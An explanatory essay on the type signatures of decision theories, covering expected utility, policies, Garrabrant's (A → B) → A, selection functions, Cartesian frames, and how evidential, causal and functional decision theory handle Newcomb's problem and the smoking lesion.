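# Type signatures of decision theories: what a decision procedure takes as input, and whether it is an algorithm or a physical process

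## What is a decision theory, and what is a type signature?

Decision theory is the study of how agents with beliefs and goals choose among their options. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists all work on it. Its normative branch deals with how agents ought to choose, rather than how people in fact choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as asking how an agent's beliefs, desires and preferences must fit together for the agent to count as rational. Philosophers in the normative branch mostly leave aside whether the agent wants good things or has sensible beliefs about its situation. The orthodox theory is expected utility theory, and the main competing versions of it in the current debate are evidential, causal and functional decision theory.

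### Acts, states, outcomes and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the parts of a decision with someone choosing whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. An *act* is something the walker can do, here taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. A *state* is a way the world might be that is outside her control and affects the result, here whether it rains. An *outcome* is a result she cares about for its own sake, such as being wet. In the simplest version of the framework, exactly one state holds, no state rules out any act, and the act and state together determine the outcome.

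Each state also has a *probability*, a number between 0 and 1. Most decision theorists read it as the agent's degree of confidence, though some read it as an objective chance or as the confidence that the evidence warrants. Each outcome has a *utility*, a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (utility 5) | dry but encumbered (utility 5) |
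| Leave the umbrella | wet (utility 0) | dry and unencumbered (utility 10) |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how probable it is if the agent does the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, supposing A) × U(o)

The sum runs over every outcome o. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. According to expected utility theory, the walker should choose the act with the highest expected utility, so she should take the umbrella.

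The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose that being dry but encumbered is worth 4 to her, being wet 2, and being dry and unencumbered 8. She ranks the outcomes as before, but taking the umbrella now comes to 4 and leaving it comes to 4.4, so she should leave it. Changing the relative gaps between the utilities can change the advice, but multiplying them all by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each never does.

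Utility is also different from money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to do so, because each extra ducat means less to someone who already has many. Decision theorists often state their puzzles in dollars anyway and ask the reader to treat the amounts as utilities.

In the umbrella case, the words "supposing A" in the formula make no difference to the probability of rain. Carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather, so the walker can use 0.6 for rain whichever act she considers. The words matter when an act is evidence about a state that it does not cause. "Supposing A" then means different things in the evidential and causal theories, so they can give opposite advice for the same table of utilities.

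### Type signatures

A function turns each input of some kind into an output of some kind. Its *type signature* is a statement of those two kinds, which mathematicians and programmers write as A → B. Take two functions that everybody uses:

- date of birth: Person → Date
- day of the week: Date → Weekday

We can chain these together because "date of birth" outputs a date, which "day of the week" takes as its input. The result has the signature Person → Weekday and gives the day of the week on which a person was born. The reverse order doesn't work, because "day of the week" outputs a weekday and "date of birth" needs a person as its input. Programmers call this kind of mistake a type error.

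A type signature does not specify how a function computes its output. One person might find the weekday of a date by turning the pages of a diary and another by mental arithmetic, but both compute the same function, of type Date → Weekday.

The parts of the umbrella problem have types too. The walker's probabilities have the type State → Number, and her utilities have the type Outcome → Number. Each row of the table is a function of type State → Outcome. For example, leaving the umbrella takes rain to "wet" and no rain to "dry and unencumbered". The statistician Leonard Savage built his version of the theory on this idea, defining an act as a function from states to outcomes.

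Now let the walker hear a weather forecast before she leaves. She could make a plan in advance that covers whatever she might hear. Decision theorists call such a plan a *policy*, and its type is

Observation → Act

With two possible forecasts and two acts, there are four policies: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only if the forecast is for rain, or take it only if the forecast is for dry weather. To get an act from a policy, the walker has to apply the policy to the forecast she hears. So "which act is best, now that I have heard the forecast?" and "which policy is best?" have different kinds of answer. Both answers lead to the same behaviour in the umbrella case, but they may lead to different behaviour in problems where somebody else predicts the agent's policy and acts on the prediction.

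### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Most of the literature discusses the same two thought experiments. The physicist William Newcomb devised the older one, Newcomb's problem, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. Versions differ in how accurate the predictor is. The one below comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which proposed the theory of that name.

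A player faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted the player's choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. Nothing the player does now can change what is in the opaque box.

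| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers point out that people who take only the opaque box almost always leave with a million dollars, and that people who take both almost never do. Two-boxers reply that the million is either already in the box or not, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more either way.

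The second thought experiment is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the other player is an exact copy of the agent. They sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each knows that the other reasons the same way. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing.

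Those who favour defecting argue that the agent cannot influence the copy and gains $1,000 by defecting, whatever the copy does. Those who favour cooperating argue that the agent and the copy reason the same way and will make the same choice, so the agent should compare only the outcomes of both cooperating and both defecting.

The payoff table is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the contents of the opaque box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two are fundamentally the same problem. But a copy clearly runs the same reasoning as the agent, while a predictor might make her forecasts in some other way, and this difference becomes important later.

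### Criterion, procedure and design

People who argue about these cases sometimes mean different things by "decision theory". The term can mean a criterion for which choices are rational, a procedure that an agent could follow, or a design for building an agent. Everyday definitions tend to blur these meanings. For example, Bloom's *Decision theory* defines the field as the study of "principles and algorithms for making correct decisions", but a principle for judging a decision need not be an algorithm for reaching one.

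The types bring the difference out. Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, uses the term *decision-point* for an agent's state of mind (what she believes and wants) together with the acts open to her. A criterion of rational choice takes a decision-point and one of those acts, and returns a verdict:

Decision-point × Act → {rational, not rational}

The sign × means that the function needs both inputs. The signature doesn't describe how the agent came to choose. A walker who has never heard of probability and picks up her umbrella out of habit satisfies the expected utility criterion, as long as taking it was the act with the highest expected utility given her own beliefs and preferences. Many theorists intend expected utility in this sense. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* presents it as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, and explains that rational people need only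 act *as if* they were maximising expected utility.

A decision procedure, by contrast, has to come up with the act:

Decision-point → Act

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, uses chess to illustrate the gap between a criterion and a procedure. A player who knows only that checkmate wins has almost no help with her opening move. She needs working rules, such as not bringing the queen out too early. One could try to turn any criterion into a procedure by testing every available act and returning one that passes, but several acts may tie, so the procedure needs a further rule for choosing among them. The testing may also take far too long. MacAskill says that surveying every possible act and every state he gives some credence to would take him years, so he relies on rough heuristics instead.

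A designer stands outside the agent and asks which procedure to put into it. For this purpose Demski defines a decision problem as a function, possibly with some randomness in it, that takes a whole procedure and returns a utility and a world, where the world is a record of what happened:

Procedure → Utility × World

In this form, Newcomb's problem is a short program. It runs the procedure once on a description of the two boxes to find out what the player would do. It sets the prediction to that answer 99 times in 100, and to the opposite answer otherwise. It then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, runs the procedure again to get the player's actual choice, and returns the winnings and the record. Demski allows a problem to run the procedure any number of times and on different decision-points, but not to read its source code. Two procedures that always give the same answers must therefore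 earn the same expected winnings, even if they work differently inside.

A theory of design takes such a problem, or a wide range of them, and returns a procedure:

(Procedure → Utility × World) → Procedure

A procedure is already a function, so a theory of design is a function that takes functions of functions as its input, which makes it very different from a verdict on a single act. Researchers who want to build artificial agents often use "decision theory" in this sense. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) look for an ideal procedure that artificial systems could approximate. Oesterheld (2019) distinguishes the philosophical question of which decision theory is right from the question of how to build a machine whose behaviour matches a given theory.

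Wyeth's *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* divides the field slightly differently, into theories of the best action, the best policy and the best agent. An agent in his sense is a physical thing that somebody has to build and that can run short of computing power. He notes that people already call all three "decision theory".

Newcomb's problem shows why the senses need separating. A causal decision theorist can consistently hold that two-boxing is rational for a player once the predictor has filled the boxes, and that an engineer should build a machine that one-boxes if the predictor has yet to examine it, because the engineer's work affects the prediction while the player's choice does not. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against causal decision theory because they think a correct theory should endorse its own use. MacAskill thinks they confuse two categories. He takes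 them to be answering a question about procedures when they argue that agents who follow their theory end up richer, whereas philosophers propose the causal and evidential theories as criteria for judging acts.

MacAskill is right that success as a procedure does not by itself make something the correct criterion of rational action. But the formulas are not inherently criteria or procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that their equation for evidential decision theory can be read as a constraint on how the agent evaluates her acts, as advice about what information she needs and how to use it, or as an algorithm that a person or a machine could carry out step by step. We can compare the three theories as algorithms, as long as we don't take the result to settle which acts are rational.

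Even after a theorist chooses one of these senses, the instruction to maximise expected utility does not fully specify a decision procedure. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) calls the question of how to define that instruction concretely "surprisingly subtle and contested". The input is unspecified because the question "what would happen if I chose this?" has at least three meanings, and an agent needs different information to answer each. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* lists them: what to expect on learning that one chooses the act, what would change if an outside cause set the act, and what else would be different if one's decision procedure gave that output. The procedure's output is also unspecified, and could be a single act or a policy.

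The last blank is the agent making the choice. Traditional models place the agent outside her environment, acting on it through a known function. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise when the agent is a physical system inside the world she is trying to change. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, the same reasoning takes place in two rooms, so the "I" in "if I cooperate" might refer to the body in one room or to the reasoning in both.

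## Is deciding just turning a map from acts to outcomes into an act?

An agent who knew what each of her acts would lead to would have one thing left to do, which is to pick one. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, proposed in a 2018 post that this step is the core of agency. The post takes its title, *(A → B) → A*, from the type signature he had in mind. A is the set of acts and B is the set of outcomes. The inner arrow, A → B, is a map that gives the outcome of each act, so the full signature describes a procedure that takes such a map and returns an act:

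(Act → Outcome) → Act

The best-known function of this kind is *argmax*. It takes a function from a set A to the real numbers (ℝ) and returns a member of A at which the function is highest, so its type is (A → ℝ) → A. Given the expected utilities in the umbrella problem, 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it, argmax returns the act "take". The related function *max* returns the number 5.

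Argmax needs numbers, but the map from acts to outcomes returns outcomes such as "wet". The walker's utility function, of type Outcome → Number, converts each outcome to a number. Applying it after the map gives a function of type Act → Number, which argmax can use. The combined procedure has Garrabrant's type, with the walker's utilities built in, so a change in her tastes changes the procedure itself, while a change in the weather changes only the map it receives.

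Argmax can also fail to return an answer, because there may be no best act. For example, someone might be allowed to name any number below 1 and receive that many dollars. Whatever number she names, she would receive more by naming a slightly higher one.

Readers of Garrabrant's post worked out that no procedure of this type can work for all acts and outcomes without knowing anything about them. It must know at least one act, or it would have nothing to return when the map is uninformative. A procedure that knows one act and nothing else must always return that act. To do better, it needs more information, such as a ranking of the outcomes.

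### Arrows as functions and arrows as causes

So far the arrows have stood for functions, but Garrabrant prefers to read them as causation. On that reading, the fact that A causes B causes A to happen. The walker takes her umbrella because umbrellas keep people dry, and she would leave it at home if they stopped doing so.

The causal reading is stricter than the functional one. A procedure that returns "take" for every map has the type (A → B) → A when the arrows are functions, because a function may ignore its input. It fails the causal test because the walker would carry the umbrella whatever effect umbrellas had. Read only as a function type, the signature therefore doesn't distinguish agents from things that always do the same thing.

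The two readings can also differ about the inner arrow, A → B. If the arrows are functions, it is naturally the agent's description of what her acts lead to, but if they are causes, it is what her acts really lead to. Suppose the umbrella has a hole she doesn't know about. She applies her procedure k to her own map f and takes the umbrella, aiming to stay dry, which is the outcome f(k(f)). She gets wet instead, which is the outcome t(k(f)) under the true map t. One commenter on *(A → B) → A* drew this distinction and suggested measuring how similar the two outcomes are.

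Garrabrant also offers gradient descent as an example, though he calls the comparison a stretch. Gradient descent lowers the value of a function by repeatedly making small changes to its input. Each step has the same form as his type, because it takes a map from small changes in the input to small changes in the value and returns one of those changes in the input.

### The smallest case

Suppose there are two acts, taking the umbrella and leaving it, and two outcomes, dry and wet. There are four possible maps, because each act can lead to either outcome.

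| Map | Take | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Dry either way | dry | dry |
| Umbrella helps | dry | wet |
| Umbrella hurts | wet | dry |
| Wet either way | wet | wet |

A procedure assigns one of two acts to each of the four maps, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 procedures. Four of them keep the walker dry whenever that is possible. They return "take" if the umbrella helps and "leave" if it hurts, and they differ only on the two maps where her choice makes no difference. Another four get her wet whenever possible. The remaining eight return the same act whether the umbrella helps or hurts, so they don't select for either outcome.

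With four maps and only two acts, each of the 16 procedures must return the same act for at least two maps. Ten acts and two outcomes allow 1,024 maps. Whenever more than one outcome is possible, there are more maps than acts, so every procedure must return the same act for at least two maps. Garrabrant calls such procedures "lossy".

He derives this from a theorem of the mathematician William Lawvere, which generalises a well-known argument about infinite sets. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some procedure k returned a different act for every map. Then k would return each act for at most one map. We can therefore define a new map g as follows. If k returns an act a for some map f, g gives a the opposite outcome to the one f gives it, so dry becomes wet and wet becomes dry. Any other act can have either outcome. Since g is itself a map, k returns some act for it. By definition, g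 must give that act the opposite of the outcome g gives it, which is impossible.

The construction works because swapping dry and wet changes both outcomes. By Lawvere's theorem, the same argument works whenever some function from outcomes to outcomes has no *fixed point* (an outcome it leaves unchanged). For ordinary sets, such a function exists whenever there are at least two outcomes.

A commenter objected that the theorem shows too little, since everybody knows that two different functions can have the same argmax. The objection seems right. Given the utilities in the umbrella problem, the walker should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half, so she loses nothing by treating a 60% chance and a 90% chance alike. An observer can't work out her whole map from her act, but that isn't a flaw in how she decides.

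### Two agents facing each other

Garrabrant had another reason for caring about the loss. In a game between two players, the outcome for each depends on both acts. If we fix the second player's act, the first player has a map from her own acts to outcomes, and her procedure turns that map into an act. Her act then determines a map for the second player, whose procedure turns it into an act. This act may differ from the one we originally fixed for the second player.

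Matching pennies is an example of the problem. Each player shows heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second shows heads, the first should show heads, but then the second should show tails. The first should then show tails too, and the second should switch back to heads. No pair of acts is consistent with both players' procedures.

Garrabrant writes that such a cycle makes no sense unless the agents' procedures are lossy. Both procedures in matching pennies are lossy, because each takes one of four possible maps from acts to winning or losing and returns one of only two acts, but the contradiction remains. To avoid it, the procedures must ignore any difference between maps that would otherwise carry around the loop. They do this in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each map holds the other player's act fixed, and defecting pays $1,000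 more on either map, so each procedure returns "defect" both times and the loop settles at once.

Game theorists deal with matching pennies by letting players randomise. If each player shows heads with probability one half, neither can gain by changing how she plays. A set of strategies with this property is a *Nash equilibrium*, and John Nash proved that every finite game has one if players may randomise. *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (Hedges 2013) extends the result to games in which functions of Garrabrant's type describe the players.

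### Selection functions

Hedges was building on work by the computer scientists Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva, who had studied this type some years before Garrabrant's post. Escardó and Oliva (2010), in *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion, and Backward Induction*, call any function of type (A → R) → A a *selection function*, where R is a set of results that need not be numbers. They pair it with a *quantifier*, of type (A → R) → R, which returns a result instead of an act. Argmax is a selection function and max is the quantifier that goes with it. In general, a selection function ε goes with a quantifier φ if, for every map p,

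φ(p) = p(ε(p))

The act that ε selects always leads to the result that φ returns. We can think of the quantifier as the goal and the selection function as a way to reach it. The four dryness-seeking procedures in the umbrella case all have the same quantifier, which returns "dry" if at least one act leads to dry and "wet" otherwise. The 16 procedures yield only four quantifiers because the quantifier leaves out how a procedure breaks ties.

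Some quantifiers have no selection function. A quantifier that returns "dry" for every map has none, because no act leads to "dry" when both acts lead to getting wet. Some selection functions have little to do with pursuing a good result. Escardó and Oliva mention the drinker paradox, which says that every pub contains a person who drinks if and only if everybody there drinks. A function that finds such a person picks someone who isn't drinking, if there is one, and anyone otherwise. It takes a map from people to "drinks" or "doesn't drink" and returns a person, so it has the same type as argmax.

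Selection functions become more useful when choices come one after another. Escardó and Oliva (2011), in *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, describe a driver who chooses a petrol station, after which the owner of the stations chooses which fuel to sell her. The driver wants to pay as little as possible and the owner wants her to pay as much as possible. Take these prices per litre:

| | Regular | Premium |
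|---|---|---|
| North station | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| South station | 1.60 | 1.75 |

The driver's selection function ε picks the option with the lowest price, and the owner's selection function δ picks the one with the highest. The *product* of the two, written ε ⊗ δ, combines them as follows, where q(x, y) is the price of fuel y at station x:

1. For each station x, apply δ to the prices there to find the owner's reply b(x). He sells premium at both stations.
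2. Work out what each station will really cost the driver, q(x, b(x)). The north station will cost 1.90 and the south station 1.75.
3. Apply ε to those two prices to get the driver's choice, a. She goes to the south station.
4. Return the pair (a, b(a)), which is the south station and premium fuel.

This is *backward induction*, the standard method of solving a game by starting from the last move. The cheapest fuel is regular at the north station, but a driver who went there for it would pay 1.90.

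The product takes a map from pairs of choices to prices and returns a pair of choices, so it is itself a selection function:

(Station × Fuel → Price) → Station × Fuel

The product of selection functions is itself a selection function, so it can go into another product, and so on for any fixed number of rounds. Escardó and Oliva prove that if each player picks the move with the highest payoff for herself, the resulting play is a Nash equilibrium. Their Haskell program for the whole calculation is about ten lines long.

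The owner sees the driver's choice before he makes his own, so the loop of the previous section doesn't arise. His half of the solution, b, is a policy of type Station → Fuel. The driver's map from stations to prices includes this policy. She can't fill in the map from the price list alone, because she also needs to predict what the owner will do.

### Adding probabilities

An act rarely leads to one certain outcome. We can allow for this by letting the map return a probability distribution over outcomes, written ΔB:

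(A → ΔB) → A

For the walker, the map now assigns leaving the umbrella a 0.6 chance of "wet" and a 0.4 chance of "dry and unencumbered". Each distribution has an expected utility for her, and argmax selects the act with the highest one. Expected utility theory therefore fits the type, as would a rule that compares acts only by their worst possible outcomes.

Probability can also go in the output. Oliva (2023), in *Selection Monad and Higher-Order Games*, considers modelling players who make mistakes with functions that return something more complicated than a single act, such as a distribution over acts. His earlier talk, *The Selection Monad Transformer* (2021), motivates this with noughts and crosses. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so every opening move is equally good under backward induction, but some openings are surely better against an opponent who sometimes makes mistakes.

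### Agents in causal graphs

John Wentworth worked out Garrabrant's causal reading in 2020 using causal graphs, diagrams with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. An ordinary node takes its value from the nodes that point to it. In Wentworth's version, an agent's node also depends on the model of the graph. The act comes before its outcome and depends on a description of how outcomes follow from acts, so the arrows don't form a loop.

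His example is an investor who can put in anything from nothing to $1. If the investment pays back $1.20 for each dollar, she puts in $1. A machine that always puts in $1 behaves identically until someone changes the rules so that the payout is $1.20 however much goes in. The machine still puts in its dollar, but the investor now keeps hers and collects the payout. On this account, a system is an agent because of how its behaviour would change if the link between act and outcome changed, and watching it in one unchanging situation would not reveal this.

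The example assumes that the investor learns of the new rules. A reader asked Wentworth why he used the same model for the world and for the agent's beliefs about it. He replied that the two match for the idealised agents of game theory, and that where they don't, describing the system as an agent no longer works. That is a demanding standard, since people with mistaken beliefs still act on purpose.

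### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's later work leaves out the procedure and studies the options. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a *Cartesian frame* as a set of acts A, a set of possible environments E, and a function that combines one of each into a possible world:

A × E → W

This is the familiar decision table, with acts as rows and environments as columns. Each column is a map of type A → W, the input to a procedure of Garrabrant's earlier type. But a frame contains no rule for choosing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's first post on the idea, explains that the theory takes as basic that the agent can choose freely among her options, and describes what she could bring about rather than what she does or should do.

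An agent can *ensure* something if at least one row contains only worlds in which it is true, and she can *control* it if she can also ensure that it is false. The walker controls whether she carries an umbrella. If we add a column in which a meteor destroys the Earth before she is born, she no longer controls this, because every row now contains a world in which she doesn't carry one.

The table also determines what an agent can observe. If the walker sees the weather before choosing, her frame has four rows, one for each policy, including "carry it only if it rains". She can observe the weather because she can make her choice depend on it. Garrabrant proves that, as long as some world is possible, no agent can both observe and control the same thing. If the walker could also control the rain, she could adopt the policy of making it rain exactly when it doesn't, which is a contradiction.

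A commitment removes rows from a frame. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take the coast, the highway or a country road, and commits not to take the country road. Her new frame has one fewer row and the same columns.

The columns matter a great deal in Newcomb's problem. Garrabrant and colleagues use the usual ones, in which the opaque box is either full or empty. But the same four outcomes also fit a frame whose columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong":

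| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the usual table for Newcomb's problem, the columns are for the opaque box being full or empty, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each. In this table, the columns are for the predictor being right or wrong, and taking both boxes pays far less if she is right and far more if she is wrong. If we add a 99% probability that she is right whichever act the player chooses, taking one box has a much higher expected payoff. Both tables satisfy the definition of a Cartesian frame, which gives no reason to prefer either. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities over environments to later work, but probabilities alone would not determine which table to use. We would also have to decide which facts stay fixed when the player considers a different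 act.

### Where the map comes from

In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer and a two-boxer can use the same utilities and the same argmax and still choose differently, because they give argmax different maps. The two-boxer's map has the same box contents for both acts, while the one-boxer's pairs taking one box with a full box and taking both with an empty one. Both procedures have the type (A → B) → A and return the best act on the map they receive. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory differ in how they build that map from what the agent believes.

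According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent inside the world faces a further difficulty because she has to optimise an environment that is "not of type 'function'". A program that simulates the umbrella problem can run once with each act and record both results, but the walker will do only one, so she has to work out what the other would have led to. Her reasoning is also part of the world she is describing.

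## What must the evidential, causal and functional theories be given as input?

A player in Newcomb's problem needs an expected utility for each of her options before argmax can pick one. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule for working it out in a form that evidential, causal and functional decision theorists can all accept:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

This is the formula from the umbrella problem, with a hooked arrow in place of "supposing" and x added for everything the agent has observed so far. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of outcome o in a hypothetical case where she does act a after observing x.

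The arrow stands for a supposition rule, which differs between the theories. A rule can only use information in the agent's world-model, so the choice of rule determines what the model must contain. James Joyce's 1999 representation theorem covers every theory of this form, so it doesn't favour any particular rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the procedure as follows. The agent has a world-model M. For each act, she makes an altered copy of M that shows how things would look if she did it. She works out the expected utility in each copy and does the act whose copy scores highest. They compare the copies to notes on scratch paper, which she uses to evaluate her options and then throws away. A supposition rule is whatever turns M and an act into one of these copies:

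World-model × Act → Hypothetical

Their example of how two rules can disagree is an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that a sensible person took the $1, we should suspect that she had a reason, such as a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she took the $100 and we ask what would have happened had she taken the $1, we should answer that she would have been $99 poorer. Evidential decision theorists evaluate an act by asking what we should expect on learning that the agent did it. Causal and functional decision theorists ask what would happen if she did it, though they disagree about what else to change when imagining it.

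### The three formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares define the theories like this:

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

P is a probability distribution over a set of variables. ACT is the variable for what the agent does, OBS is the one for what she observes, and V is the utility of the outcome. E(V | ...) is the expected value of V given whatever follows the bar. G is a graph, and *do* is an operation on graphs explained below. The types are:

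| Theory | Type signature |
|---|---|
| EDT | Distribution × Observation → Act |
| CDT | Distribution × Causal graph × Observation → Act |
| FDT | Distribution × Dependence graph × Observation → Act |

G stands for a causal graph in the CDT formula and a graph of subjunctive dependence in the FDT formula. A graph of subjunctive dependence has causal arrows and also arrows from the outputs of mathematical functions to the physical things that compute or predict them. An ordinary causal graph would be the wrong type of input for FDT because it has no node for the output of the agent's decision function.

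FDT also needs a richer distribution P, which must cover mathematical facts as well as physical ones. For example, P might contain a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336. Another variable represents the output of FDT itself when it runs on the agent's own P, G and x. The quotation marks in the formula show that this is the name of a variable inside the model. Yudkowsky and Soares use underlining for the same purpose. The agent can name the variable without knowing its value. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves, so a model can contain a name for itself despite the apparent circularity.

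The observation x also enters the formulas differently. Evidential and causal agents condition on x, and so discard every possibility in which they observe something else. In FDT, x appears only in the name of the variable the agent intervenes on, so an agent who observes something different intervenes on a different variable. This difference has no effect in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, where the player observes nothing relevant before she chooses.

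### The do operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do operator to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. In the philosopher James Woodward's example, a falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but forcing the needle down won't cause one.

In Pearl's graphs, the probability of each variable depends directly only on the variables with arrows into it. For Newcomb's problem, let D be the player's disposition (one-boxer or two-boxer), A her act and B the contents of the opaque box. Her disposition influences both her act and the prediction, so D has an arrow to A and another to B. The probability of any combination is then

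P(D, A, B) = P(D) × P(A | D) × P(B | D)

The operation do(A = a) sets A to a and cuts every arrow into A. This removes the middle factor:

P(D, B | do(A = a)) = P(D) × P(B | D)

Everything downstream of A, such as the player's winnings, then changes to match. But the act no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the box is equally likely to be full whether we set the act to one-boxing or two-boxing.

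### Newcomb's problem by each formula

An EDT agent conditions on each act in turn. If she takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it and filled the opaque box. If she takes both, there is a 1% chance that the opaque box is full.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the first figure as $999,000, which is an error.) Her prior probability of one-boxing doesn't matter as long as it is neither 0 nor 1, since she can't condition on an act to which she assigns zero probability.

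A CDT agent applies the do operator to her act, so the probability p that the box is full is the same for both options.

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the value of p. If she understands her own reasoning, she will expect to take both boxes and will put p at about 1%. Taking one box is then worth $10,000 to her, and taking both is worth $11,000.

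An FDT agent uses almost the same graph, but the top node is F, the output of her decision function, instead of her disposition. She intervenes on F, which cuts no arrows because none lead into it, so the arrows from F to her act and to the prediction remain. The opaque box is 99% likely to be full if she sets F to "one box" and 1% likely if she sets it to "two boxes". Her expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 and $11,000, the same as the EDT agent's, and she takes one box.

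| | One box | Two boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | two boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |

The CDT agent could get the FDT agent's figures by intervening on her disposition. She doesn't, because her disposition formed before she arrived and nothing she does now can cause it to have been different. The FDT agent thinks of F as the answer to a calculation that she is carrying out now and the predictor carried out earlier.

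An FDT agent who follows this reasoning will be almost sure that she will take one box, and so almost sure that the opaque box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to switch to taking both, because when she asks what would happen if she did, she has to imagine her decision function giving a different output, and then the prediction would probably have been different too. Her confidence about what she will do doesn't change the graph she uses to imagine the alternative, and she can reason this way without believing that her choice sends a signal into the past.

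They also reject the two-boxers' argument that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. That comparison changes the act while holding the prediction fixed, as the do operator does in CDT. They liken it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. An FDT agent instead holds fixed the fact that the prediction almost always matches the act, and on that comparison taking both boxes is worse. Every supposition rule has its own version of this argument, so no version can be used to choose between the rules. This weakens a popular argument for two-boxing without giving a reason to one-box.

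### The smoking lesion

EDT and FDT give the same figures for Newcomb's problem. The smoking lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms described in 1980, is the usual case for telling them apart. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

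Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed that an EDT agent can reuse her probabilities from Newcomb's problem if refraining from smoking replaces one-boxing, smoking replaces two-boxing, and surviving replaces a full box. Refraining then has an expected value of $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so she refrains. Lewis called this sort of choice "an irrational policy of managing the news", because refraining would be good news about her arteries but would not improve them.

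The CDT agent can also reuse her graph. Smoking has no effect on whether she has the lesion, so she smokes and gains $1,000.

The FDT agent can't reuse her earlier graph, because it has an arrow from her decision function to the predictor's forecast, and the cancer doesn't depend on what that function outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares also have to say how the lesion leads people to smoke. They assume that it changes what the agent wants, so she runs one decision function if she has the lesion and another if she doesn't. Suppose she has the lesion and assigns probability p to having it. When she imagines her function outputting "smoke", that probability stays at p. Her output only makes a difference if she has the lesion, because otherwise the other function controls her body. The expected gain from smoking is therefore p × $1,000, so she smokes.

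So an FDT agent takes one box and smokes, a combination that neither an EDT nor a CDT agent chooses when following these formulas. This result depends on both the formula and a graph with an arrow from the function to the prediction but none from the function to the cancer.

Defenders of EDT reply with the *tickle defence*, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, an agent who notices a craving (the "tickle") already has any evidence about the lesion that her choice could provide. Among people with the same craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who refrain, so once she conditions on the craving, she should smoke. The defence adds the craving to the input x and leaves EDT's formula unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this version of EDT also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which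 removes EDT's main advantage over CDT.

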